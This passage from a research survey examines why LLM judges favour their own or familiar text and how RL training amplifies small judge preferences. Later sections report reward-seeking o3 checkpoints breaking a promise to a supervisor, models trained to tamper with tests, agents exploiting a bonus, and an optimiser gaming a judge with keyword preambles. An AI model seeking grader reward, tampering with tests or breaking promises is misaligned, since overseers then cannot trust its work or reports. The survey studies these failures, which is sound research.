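The control results also allow a less interesting explanation, that a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked about quality. The model trained on length gave its own CNN summaries about the same low score on both questions, as it would if it picked the longer summary whatever the prompt asked. The two prompts are similar and both require the answer "1" or "2", which makes this plausible. Llama 2's results were also less regular. After it was trained on CNN summaries, its recognition score on that collection rose from 0.505 to 0.592, but its preference score stayed at about 0.50.

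Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the training had made the models write better summaries, which would justify a stronger self-preference. It hadn't, since judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. But the researchers describe their evidence for a causal link as partial, and without human ratings they couldn't measure how much of the self-preference was undeserved.

Labels give more direct evidence that authorship can affect a verdict. GPT-4's score for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 when Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its author, and 0.32 when they swapped the labels. The swap lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN summaries, and it had almost no effect on Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that labels changed scores when the text stayed the same, which familiar wording can't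 explain. In ordinary training, though, the prompt doesn't include the author's name, so the judge would have to infer authorship from the text.

Pombal and colleagues tested this more realistic case by asking judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval, where they were too close to distinguish. The differences on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench fit the recognition explanation, but a judge might also identify a program as its own because it looks familiar or correct, and either could raise the judge's score even if authorship played no role.

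Attempts to remove self-preference by changing a judge's internal activations suggest that the bias has no single source. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used steering vectors, which push a model's processing in a chosen direction. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, while a prompt warning the judge about the bias reversed none. But the vectors also reversed many verdicts in which the judge was right to prefer its own answer.

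### Shared mistakes

A judge without an answer key is likely to accept any wrong answer that it would also have given. Related models may share more of these mistakes because they share training data.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, the chance that the two models would choose the same option. CAPA compares it with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

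CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on 41% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3). If they actually agree on 70%, their CAPA score is 0.49. A score of zero means they agree no more often than their accuracy would predict. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which would be missed by checking only whether each answer is right.

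Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

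Across all the models, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Accurate models get higher scores and also tend to resemble strong judges, so the correlation with accuracy held fixed is more useful. It ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma judges. But models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and Goel and colleagues did not separate the two. They say a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which remains an open problem.

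Their training experiment bears more directly on what a policy learns. They trained larger student models on answers from smaller supervisor models, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The students learned from the supervisor's answers, not from a judge's scores on their own, but the result suggests that a model learns less from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes.

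A judge from another developer may still make mistakes similar to those of the model being trained. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the wording of answers while trying to preserve their content. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each answer. The judges then compared pairs in which only one answer was correct. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the correlation between choosing that answer and identifying it as its own was 0.63.

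Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges more likely to reject their own wrong answers. The following judges were a further check on the original five:

| Judge | Rejects own wrong answer: before | After | Identifies own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
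| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked by making the answers harder to recognise. Loss of quality doesn't seem to explain the change. Human annotators found no difference between the original and altered answers, and judges reacted more strongly to edits to their own answers than to edits to other models' answers.

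The table gives some reason to doubt that. Mistral Small improved the most, although it seldom identified its own answers even before the change. Replacing a word the judge chose with a synonym also makes the text more surprising to that judge, so familiar wording could explain the result equally well. The same problem affects Chen, Wang and colleagues' finding that a unified style lowers the DBG score. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the score falls by a third to a half.

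Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all difference in style by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, but harmful self-preference increased. The answers then differed only in content, and the judge tended to choose the one it agreed with. This increase would be expected if shared mistakes cause the bias, but not if familiar wording or recognition of style does.

They also tested wording against content by pairing the judge's wrong option with the other model's explanation and the correct option with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, so familiar wording could outweigh agreement with the answer. The weaker judges chose it less often. Familiar wording and agreement both seem to contribute, and their relative influence differs between judges.

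The swap test by Roytburg and colleagues also fits the shared-mistakes explanation, since most of the apparent self-preference remained when the wrong answer came from another model.

### Does post-training make judges prefer predictable text?

A preference for familiar wording could create a feedback loop. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also strengthened the model's preference for predictable writing, each new judge would reward such writing more than the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this and found that post-training clearly changed how models write but did not detectably change how much they prefer predictable stories when judging.

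They followed models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Each model had about 7 billion parameters and went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, and then DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The base model and the version from each later stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

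Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the stories' predictability in two ways. The "stranger's view" is a story's surprise under the other family's base model, which shows whether the story has become more predictable in general. The "family's view" is its surprise under the writer's own fully trained model minus its surprise under that model's base version. A negative value means training has made this kind of story more familiar to the family.

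| Stage | Stranger's view | Family's view (nats) | Slope as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.121 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.581 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.243 | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −0.139 | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −0.325 | +0.076 |

When an unrelated model scored the stories, nearly all of the change in familiarity came with SFT, but the family's own models scored them as increasingly familiar under DPO as well. Some of that increase reflects a style common to chatbots, since the other family's trained model also scored the stories as more familiar. Subtracting that model's scores leaves a family-specific change of 0.69 nats out of 1.02 for OLMo-2 and 0.26 out of 0.57 for Zephyr. The totals are somewhat inflated because the base and final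 models scored some stories they had written themselves.

Standard post-training can therefore produce family-specific drift. If a policy's outputs become more familiar to models in its judge's family during training, that alone doesn't show that the judge caused the change. Showing that would require a comparison run with a different judge.

For the judging test, each model compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family and gave a probability that one was better. Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted:

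probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

The last column of the table shows the slope b, which is negative when the judge prefers the more predictable story. The slopes hardly changed with training. OLMo-2's final judge has a slope of −0.069, which adds a little under 3 percentage points to the probability it gives the more predictable story in an average pair. Zephyr's judges, if anything, preferred the less predictable story.

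With only ten prompts, a small change could have gone unnoticed. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound on how much the preference for predictable stories could have grown. The bound was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo-2's base model started with a preference of about 2.6 points, so the results don't rule out a doubling.

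The experiment used only ten prompts and small models, and it doesn't test self-preference because no judge read stories from its own family. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so the results can't separate a preference for less predictable stories from a preference for stories by later models. In a follow-up meant to vary predictability within a single model, the less predictable stories often didn't make sense. The two human raters preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, so a judge with the same preference might be right.

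The result is strongest as evidence against a growing bias in set-ups like *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the judge changes along with the policy. When the judge is frozen, the size of its existing preference matters more than whether post-training enlarged it. These models had a weak preference, but they judged only unrelated text. Awuni and colleagues found a clearer link between familiarity and preference in a comparison that included same-family answers, larger judges and a wider range of tasks.

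Post-training had a larger effect on how the judges assessed creativity. Every judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models still passed this check, but every trained judge failed it. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. A policy trained on such a judge's creativity scores could earn reward for nonsense even if the judge didn't favour its own family.

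### What each explanation predicts for training

None of these experiments trained a policy on a judge's scores, so any conclusions about training are inferences. But the three explanations predict different changes, which researchers could test for with measurements before and after a training run.

If familiar wording is the cause, models in the judge's family should assign higher probability to the policy's text as training proceeds, even where its answers get no better. Held-out judges should also reward some of this change, because part of it will be a style common to all chatbots. If an unrelated model rewords the answers before the judge scores them, much of the undeserved reward should disappear.

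If the judge favours answers it recognises as its own, the effect on training depends on where the policy starts. If the policy begins as a copy of the judge, all its early answers are in effect the judge's own. Under GRPO, recognition can then affect training only if the judge recognises some answers more readily than others. A policy that starts from a different model has more room to acquire the judge's characteristic phrases. In both cases, the judge should identify more of the policy's answers as its own after training, and a false author label in the prompt should change the reward.

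If shared mistakes are the cause, the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) should rise instead, mostly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. The policy should move towards the judge's own wrong answers. Its wording need not become more familiar, and rewording the answers wouldn't help.

A same-family judge is likely to differ from an unrelated one in all three respects. If a policy trained against it turns out worse, the final scores alone are not enough to explain why. That would require separately measuring how predictable the policy's text is to the judge, how well the judge recognises who wrote it, and how often the two give the same wrong answers.

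## How could training turn a small preference into a large change?

A judge with only a slight preference for familiar text can change a policy a lot, because training applies that preference at every step and the effects accumulate. The size of the change depends on the KL penalty, how the training method compares answers, and whether the policy learns to predict which answers the judge will prefer.

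### A simple model of the pull

Suppose a judge's score for an answer y is the answer's quality plus a bonus for text that the judge finds probable:

score(y) = quality(y) + a × log p_J(y)

Here p_J(y) is the judge's own probability of writing y in response to the prompt, and a is how strongly the judge favours familiar text. The formula is an illustration, and real judges need not follow it, although several of those that Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did.

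Training maximises the policy's average score minus b times its KL divergence from the starting policy, π_ref. To find the best policy, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score ÷ b), then divide by the total, Z, so that the new probabilities sum to one. Call the result q. For any policy π, the objective equals b × log Z minus b times the divergence of π from q. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals q, so q is the best policy:

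best policy(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(quality(y) ÷ b) × p_J(y)^(a/b)

Training weights each response by the probability the judge assigns to it, raised to the power a/b, where a is the strength of the judge's preference for familiar text and b is the weight of the KL penalty. A weak preference can therefore have the same effect under a weak penalty as a strong preference has under a strong one.

Take two equally good phrasings, of which the starting policy uses the first 60% of the time. If the judge would use the first 80% of the time and a/b is 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the best policy uses the first phrasing 86% of the time. The same calculation for other judges gives:

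| Judge's own use of the two phrasings | Best policy, a/b = 1 | Best policy, a/b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 86/14 | over 99.9/under 0.1 |
| 60/40 (identical to the policy) | 69/31 | 92/8 |
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 20/80 | 27/73 | 0.1/99.9 |

If the judge prefers different phrasing from the policy, training moves the policy towards the judge's phrasing and can reverse the policy's original preference. If the judge is identical to the policy, training can't reverse which of two equally good answers the policy is more likely to give. It mainly makes the policy's answers less varied, as phrasing that was already common becomes more common.

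Changing the judge's family may therefore not solve the problem. If an unrelated judge favors text familiar to it just as strongly, it still biases the policy in a different direction, and it may move the policy further from its starting habits than an identical judge would. A same-family judge that isn't a copy of the policy presumably falls somewhere in between.

Both effects lower the policy's average surprise, so separating them also requires measuring how varied the policy's answers are. If each phrasing counts as one token and a/b = 1, average surprise falls from 0.78 to 0.42 nats under the 80/20 judge. Under the identical judge it falls from 0.67 to 0.64 nats, although the policy has learned no new habit.

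### How small can the preference be?

Reward models commonly treat the log-odds of a preference as a difference in reward, so a judge that prefers one of two phrasings 53% of the time gives it a reward advantage of log(53 ÷ 47), or 0.12. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's test, the final OLMo-2 judge preferred the more predictable of two average stories about 53% of the time. If the policy starts at 50/50 and b is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy uses the favoured phrasing 53% of the time with b = 1, 77% with b = 0.1 and 95% with b = 0.04. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, but with rewards that GRPO had rescaled, so the 95% figure is only a rough guide to real training.

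Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows, so any consistent preference in the judge decides every tie between otherwise equal answers. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse onto one outcome, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

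In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derived the version of the formula in which p_J is the starting policy. The starting probabilities are then raised to the power 1 + a/b, so any positive a sharpens them. They were studying human feedback, and in 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct, the raters' helpfulness scores still favoured the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The fitted value of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Training on human ratings would therefore also cause some drift towards typical text, and only drift beyond that amount could come from the judge's family.

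Those fitted values can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. A weight that small can still matter, because two 200-token answers whose surprise differs by 0.1 nats per token differ by 20 nats in total.

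The model also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not. The example leaves out quality, which works against the narrowing if the rarer phrasing is better. With an identical judge at a/b = 1, a quality advantage of b for the rarer phrasing would lower the first phrasing's share to 45% instead of raising it to 69%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the optimum is narrower than the range of human answers depends on the reward, the starting policy and the human answers.

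### What GRPO cancels and what it magnifies

If a Qwen judge gives the same bonus to every answer from a Qwen policy, the bonus cancels under GRPO, as general leniency does. Most studies of finished text measure a judge's preference for its own family over other families, so the preference they measure has no direct effect on this kind of training. It would matter if the group included answers from several models, or if DPO pairs compared the policy's answers with another model's.

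GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which preserves differences among the policy's own answers, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify them. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers, and the judge gives 0.71 to the four with familiar phrasing and 0.70 to the other four. The average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the judge had given scores of 1 and 0.

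Real scores also vary for other reasons, which weakens the effect. With random scoring noise of 0.05, the gap between the two kinds of answer shrinks from 2 to about 0.2. If genuine differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap shrinks to about 0.05. Small preferences therefore have the most influence when the answers are otherwise tied.

However, noise limits the preference's effect on the policy only briefly, because the noise changes direction from prompt to prompt and the preference doesn't. In the example with noise of 0.05, the gap varies randomly by about 0.7 on a single prompt, so after about 50 prompts the average gap of 0.2 is twice its standard error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how inconsistent judges make GRPO less likely to give an answer an advantage with the right sign, but it treats the judges' errors as independent. A preference for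 familiar wording is a more persistent error because averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it.

The effect also depends on how often the policy writes the favoured phrasing. If only one of the eight answers has it, that answer's advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. But if the phrasing never appears, GRPO can't reinforce it. So a judge with very different habits may have less influence than the simple model predicts, at least until the policy happens to write something like the judge's style.

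*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how GRPO can magnify a small reward when all attempts in a group otherwise score the same, though it uses a rule-based bonus instead of a judge. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure none, and the agents got a small bonus when their predictions of what they would observe next improved. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus could account for most of the remaining variation. If the only variation comes from a bonus of λ × s, where λ is a fixed weight and s is the bonus score before weighting, GRPO divides λ × (s − average s) by λ times the standard deviation of s, so λ cancels.

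Making the bonus smaller therefore didn't help. With λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were all between about 7 and 9. Every run ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%, although the agents predicted their observations almost perfectly. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the bonus. The agents could easily exploit this bonus by making their surroundings predictable, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a judge's preference would do.

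*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in image generation, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt. Training against one reward model led to oversaturated images, and training against another led to unnaturally dark ones. The researchers replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, which made training more stable. Win rates help when small gaps in score are mostly noise, but they wouldn't remove a consistent preference. If a judge always chose the familiar phrasing in the eight-answer example and split the other comparisons evenly, the familiar answers would win 79% of their comparisons and the others 21%.

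### Reward scales and group sizes

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small preferences less when rewards are yes-or-no. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that in a group of up to 16 answers with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so the division at most roughly doubles one group's weight relative to another's. If a judge accepts the familiar phrasing 71% of the time and the other 70%, their advantages differ by only about 0.02 on average. But if the judge has a sharp threshold and the two phrasings fall on either side of it, a tiny preference becomes a consistent yes for one and no for the other.

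Training can magnify small differences in reward, and finer scores are more vulnerable to this. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, the reward was the share of people who had named an item. An item named by one person out of 40 could receive the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One Llama-3.2-3B run with this reward diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, but a Qwen3.5-2B run with a length control trained normally. The paper therefore treats the magnification as a worst case. A judge that averages its verdicts over a long rubric also produces fractional scores, so it could have the same problem.

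*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per group, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 therefore have the same effect as scores of 0.9 and 0.1, much as in standard DPO.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the average but skips the division. In the eight-answer example, the advantages would be +0.005 and −0.005, in proportion to the judge's preference. Whether the change helps depends on the task. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a GLM-4.5-Air model to forecast events and found that the division made the model's probabilities too extreme. Removing the division improved the probabilities without a significant change in accuracy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, GRPO's average scores with and without the division were within 0.003 of each other in almost every setting. Skipping the division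 limits how much the judge's preference is magnified, but the preference remains in the reward, and a long run could still move the model toward it.

### When the reward is the model's own log-probability

In the limiting case of the simple model, the judge and the policy are the same language model, and the reward is its log-probability for the answer. Training then rewards only how familiar the answer is to the model, regardless of quality. Researchers use this reward deliberately because a model's confidence can indicate whether its answer is correct.

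Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process sharpening. As the KL penalty approaches zero, the best policy always gives the answer that the starting model found most probable. In one test, they sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable, without any training. Across six tasks and seven models, this often gave higher accuracy than choosing the most probable token at each step. On mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct answers had noticeably higher probability than its wrong ones. Sharpening helps when good answers already have enough probability for the model to find them and the most probable answers are also good, so a moderate preference for its own text can be useful to a model.

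The shift is larger if the judge changes along with the policy. In the earlier example of two equally good phrasings, with a/b = 1, a frozen judge and a fixed reference move the policy from 60/40 to 69/31, where it stops. If each round instead uses the latest policy as both judge and reference, the first phrasing's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this repeated version mathematically in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They measure a policy's lack of confidence by κ, the average of 1/p over all prompts, where p is the probability of the policy's most likely answer to a prompt. If p is 10% for every prompt, κ is 10. Training fails on a prompt if the new policy still gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half. For a single round with n samples, they prove that the worst-case failure rate is at least of the order of √(κ₀ × log|Π|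 ÷ n), where κ₀ is the starting value of κ and |Π| is the number of policies the training could choose from. A policy that starts with little confidence therefore needs many samples.

For T rounds, they bound the share of prompts on which the most likely answer's probability is still 1 − δ or lower. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is:

(1 ÷ (γδ√n)) × [1 ÷ √c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

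Here c is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer, across all rounds and prompts, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting policy.

The theorem assumes that the best policy is among those training can reach, that c and γ stay above zero, and that the KL penalty is weak, with a constant of at most about 1/√n in the loss that Fu and colleagues analyse. Much of the result depends on the assumption about c. Because c covers every round, including the first, 1/c can't be smaller than κ₀. The first term in the brackets is therefore always at least as large as the second, and the bound alone doesn't show that repetition lets the policy overcome a poor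 start. The bound is also weak for long answers. If a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at every token, its total probability is about 7 in 10 billion, and n would have to exceed a billion just to offset the 1 ÷ √c term.

The theorem guarantees that the policy will be confident in its own favourite answer, but not that the answer is correct. It also doesn't apply to a judge that reads and grades each answer, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, because such a judge can reject an answer to which it assigns high probability.

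He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. One method, majority voting, rewards the answer that the model gives most often. At first, accuracy on three test sets was as high as with an answer key, or higher. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

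Rewarding an answer's total probability produced very short answers, since each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, which is the same as rewarding low average surprise, produced repetitive text. A policy can therefore lower its surprise by repeating itself, without adopting any recognisable family style.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. But when they trained on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on.

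### When the policy learns to model its grader

The effects described so far can occur even if the policy has no information about the judge. A capable policy might also learn to predict what its grader (the judge, program or other automated process that scores it) rewards, and tailor its outputs to score well. This could spread a preference much faster, because the policy could then apply a new prediction about the grader to tasks on which it was never rewarded for doing so.

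Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. A model trying to please its grader behaves like one trying to do what its developers want whenever the grader and the developers agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy might read that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other would read the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

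Both claims are necessary because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. Following the grader's preference therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues checked the paired method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

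They then tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed coding preferences over those of users or leadership. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

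The promise task gives the most striking result. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then can't finish its work without breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't create the dishonesty. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

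Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to tamper with the tests. On one coding preference, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also didn't test whether a shared family makes reward-seeking stronger. It could, because a policy that starts as a copy of its judge could predict the judge's score from the score it would give the answer itself. But a policy can also learn an unrelated judge's preferences from the rewards it receives, and the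 advantage of starting as a copy might shrink as training continues.

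## Do trained policies take on their judge's phrasing or tastes?

A policy can pick up a judge's hidden tastes from its scores alone. In the most direct experiment, though, researchers detected this only when the judge and the policy were the same model, and the effect was small. The evidence on whether policies adopt a judge's phrasing is weaker, because the closest studies either examined a policy only at the end of training or had no judge choosing between answers.

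### What would show drift towards the judge

Two models that took no part in the training, one from the judge's family and one from an unrelated family, can measure drift by scoring the policy's answers to the same prompts before and after training:

drift = (change in surprise under the judge's family) − (change in surprise under an unrelated family)

A negative result means that the text has become more familiar to the judge's family in particular. The subtraction removes changes that make the text more predictable to every model, such as a plainer style. To show that the judge caused the drift, researchers would also need a second run with an unrelated judge. In this invented example, a Qwen policy trains once against a Qwen judge and once against a Llama judge:

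| Judge in training | Model measuring surprise | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Qwen | Llama | 1.60 | 1.45 | −0.15 |
| Llama | Qwen | 1.20 | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Llama | Llama | 1.60 | 1.42 | −0.18 |

The first run drifts towards Qwen by −0.30 − (−0.15) = −0.15 nats per token. The second run also drifts towards Qwen, by −0.22 − (−0.18) = −0.04, although its judge was a Llama model. This can happen because the policy is itself a Qwen model, and training that strengthens its existing habits also makes its text more probable under other Qwen models. The remaining −0.11 of the first run's drift comes from the choice of judge.

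Different model families split text into different tokens, so their per-token figures aren't quite comparable. Dividing a text's total surprise by its number of characters avoids this. Repetition can also distort the figures, because repeated phrases are easy for any model to predict. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, therefore also calculate perplexity on short slices of text without the preceding text.

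The same subtraction works for tastes if scores from the judge's family and from held-out judges replace the two measures of surprise.

Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured familiarity under related and unrelated models, but they studied standard post-training and did not compare judges. The *QUBRIC* comparison changed only the judge, but it measured answer length, not phrasing.

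### Agreement between judges on finished dialogues

Song and colleagues checked whether their dementia-care policy had learned to get high scores from Qwen models in particular. The policy was a Qwen3.5-9B model trained against a frozen Qwen3.5 judge with 397 billion parameters, which scored each whole dialogue on progress with the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's state at the end. After training, the researchers generated ten dialogues for each of 200 new scenarios and had both the Qwen judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 score all 2,000 using the same instructions.

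| Score | Rank correlation between judges | Average gap on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward from the judge | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Patient's final state | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Progress with the care task | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Caregiver's manner | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Authenticity (not rewarded) | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Naturalness (not rewarded) | 0.78 | 0.09 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the ranking used to train the policy "would reproduce under a different training judge", so the policy is probably not exploiting Qwen's quirks.

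The results rule out a gross failure. An average gap of 0.05 means the Qwen judge scored at most 0.05 too high on average, relative to DeepSeek. The policy also did well with graders outside the family. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 0.82 for caregiving quality, against 0.57 for a version trained only on example dialogues, and human annotators preferred it to the other systems they compared.

But agreement on finished dialogues doesn't show how the policy would have turned out if trained against a different judge. Suppose the policy had learned to call every patient "dear", which the DeepSeek judge penalised and the Qwen judge didn't. By the end of training, DeepSeek would lower every dialogue's score by the same amount, and the two judges' rankings would still agree perfectly. The judges would have disagreed earlier, when only some dialogues contained the word and the reward could still encourage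 or discourage it.

Song and colleagues observed something close to this example. In the 200 dialogues on which the judges differed most, 28% of the disagreements concerned borderline condescending speech, including "dear". The Qwen judge tended to be slightly more lenient, but the researchers saw no systematic family bias, and the effect on the final score was below 0.05. They didn't score dialogues from before training, so they can't tell whether such language became more common during training.

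The correlation of 0.91 may also overstate the agreement that matters for training. It covers all 2,000 dialogues together, while training compares only the ten dialogues from one scenario. Some scenarios are harder than others, and any competent judge's scores will reflect that. If those differences made up 80% of the variation in scores and the judges agreed on them perfectly, a total correlation of 0.91 would imply a correlation of only about 0.55 within a scenario. Training also replaces each score with its rank among the ten, so even a tiny difference in score can change the reward.

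The two judges agreed least on naturalness, the score closest to phrasing. That could reflect a family taste or the difficulty of judging naturalness. Scoring the starting policy's dialogues with both judges would help separate these explanations, because a family taste learned in training should widen the gap between the judges' average scores. Even then, only a second training run with DeepSeek as the judge would directly test the researchers' conclusion. Their run is also a fairly weak test of a judge's influence because part of the reward came from a patient simulator.

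### Picking up a judge's vocabulary without training

An optimiser can adapt a model's wording to a judge without changing the model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions. In one set of tasks, the second model checks contract clauses against company policy. It gets separate scores for classifying each clause correctly, quoting the right passage and giving a reason that matches a human reviewer's. A language-model judge decides whether the reasons match.

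The judge gave extra weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser rewrote the instructions to make every explanation begin with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

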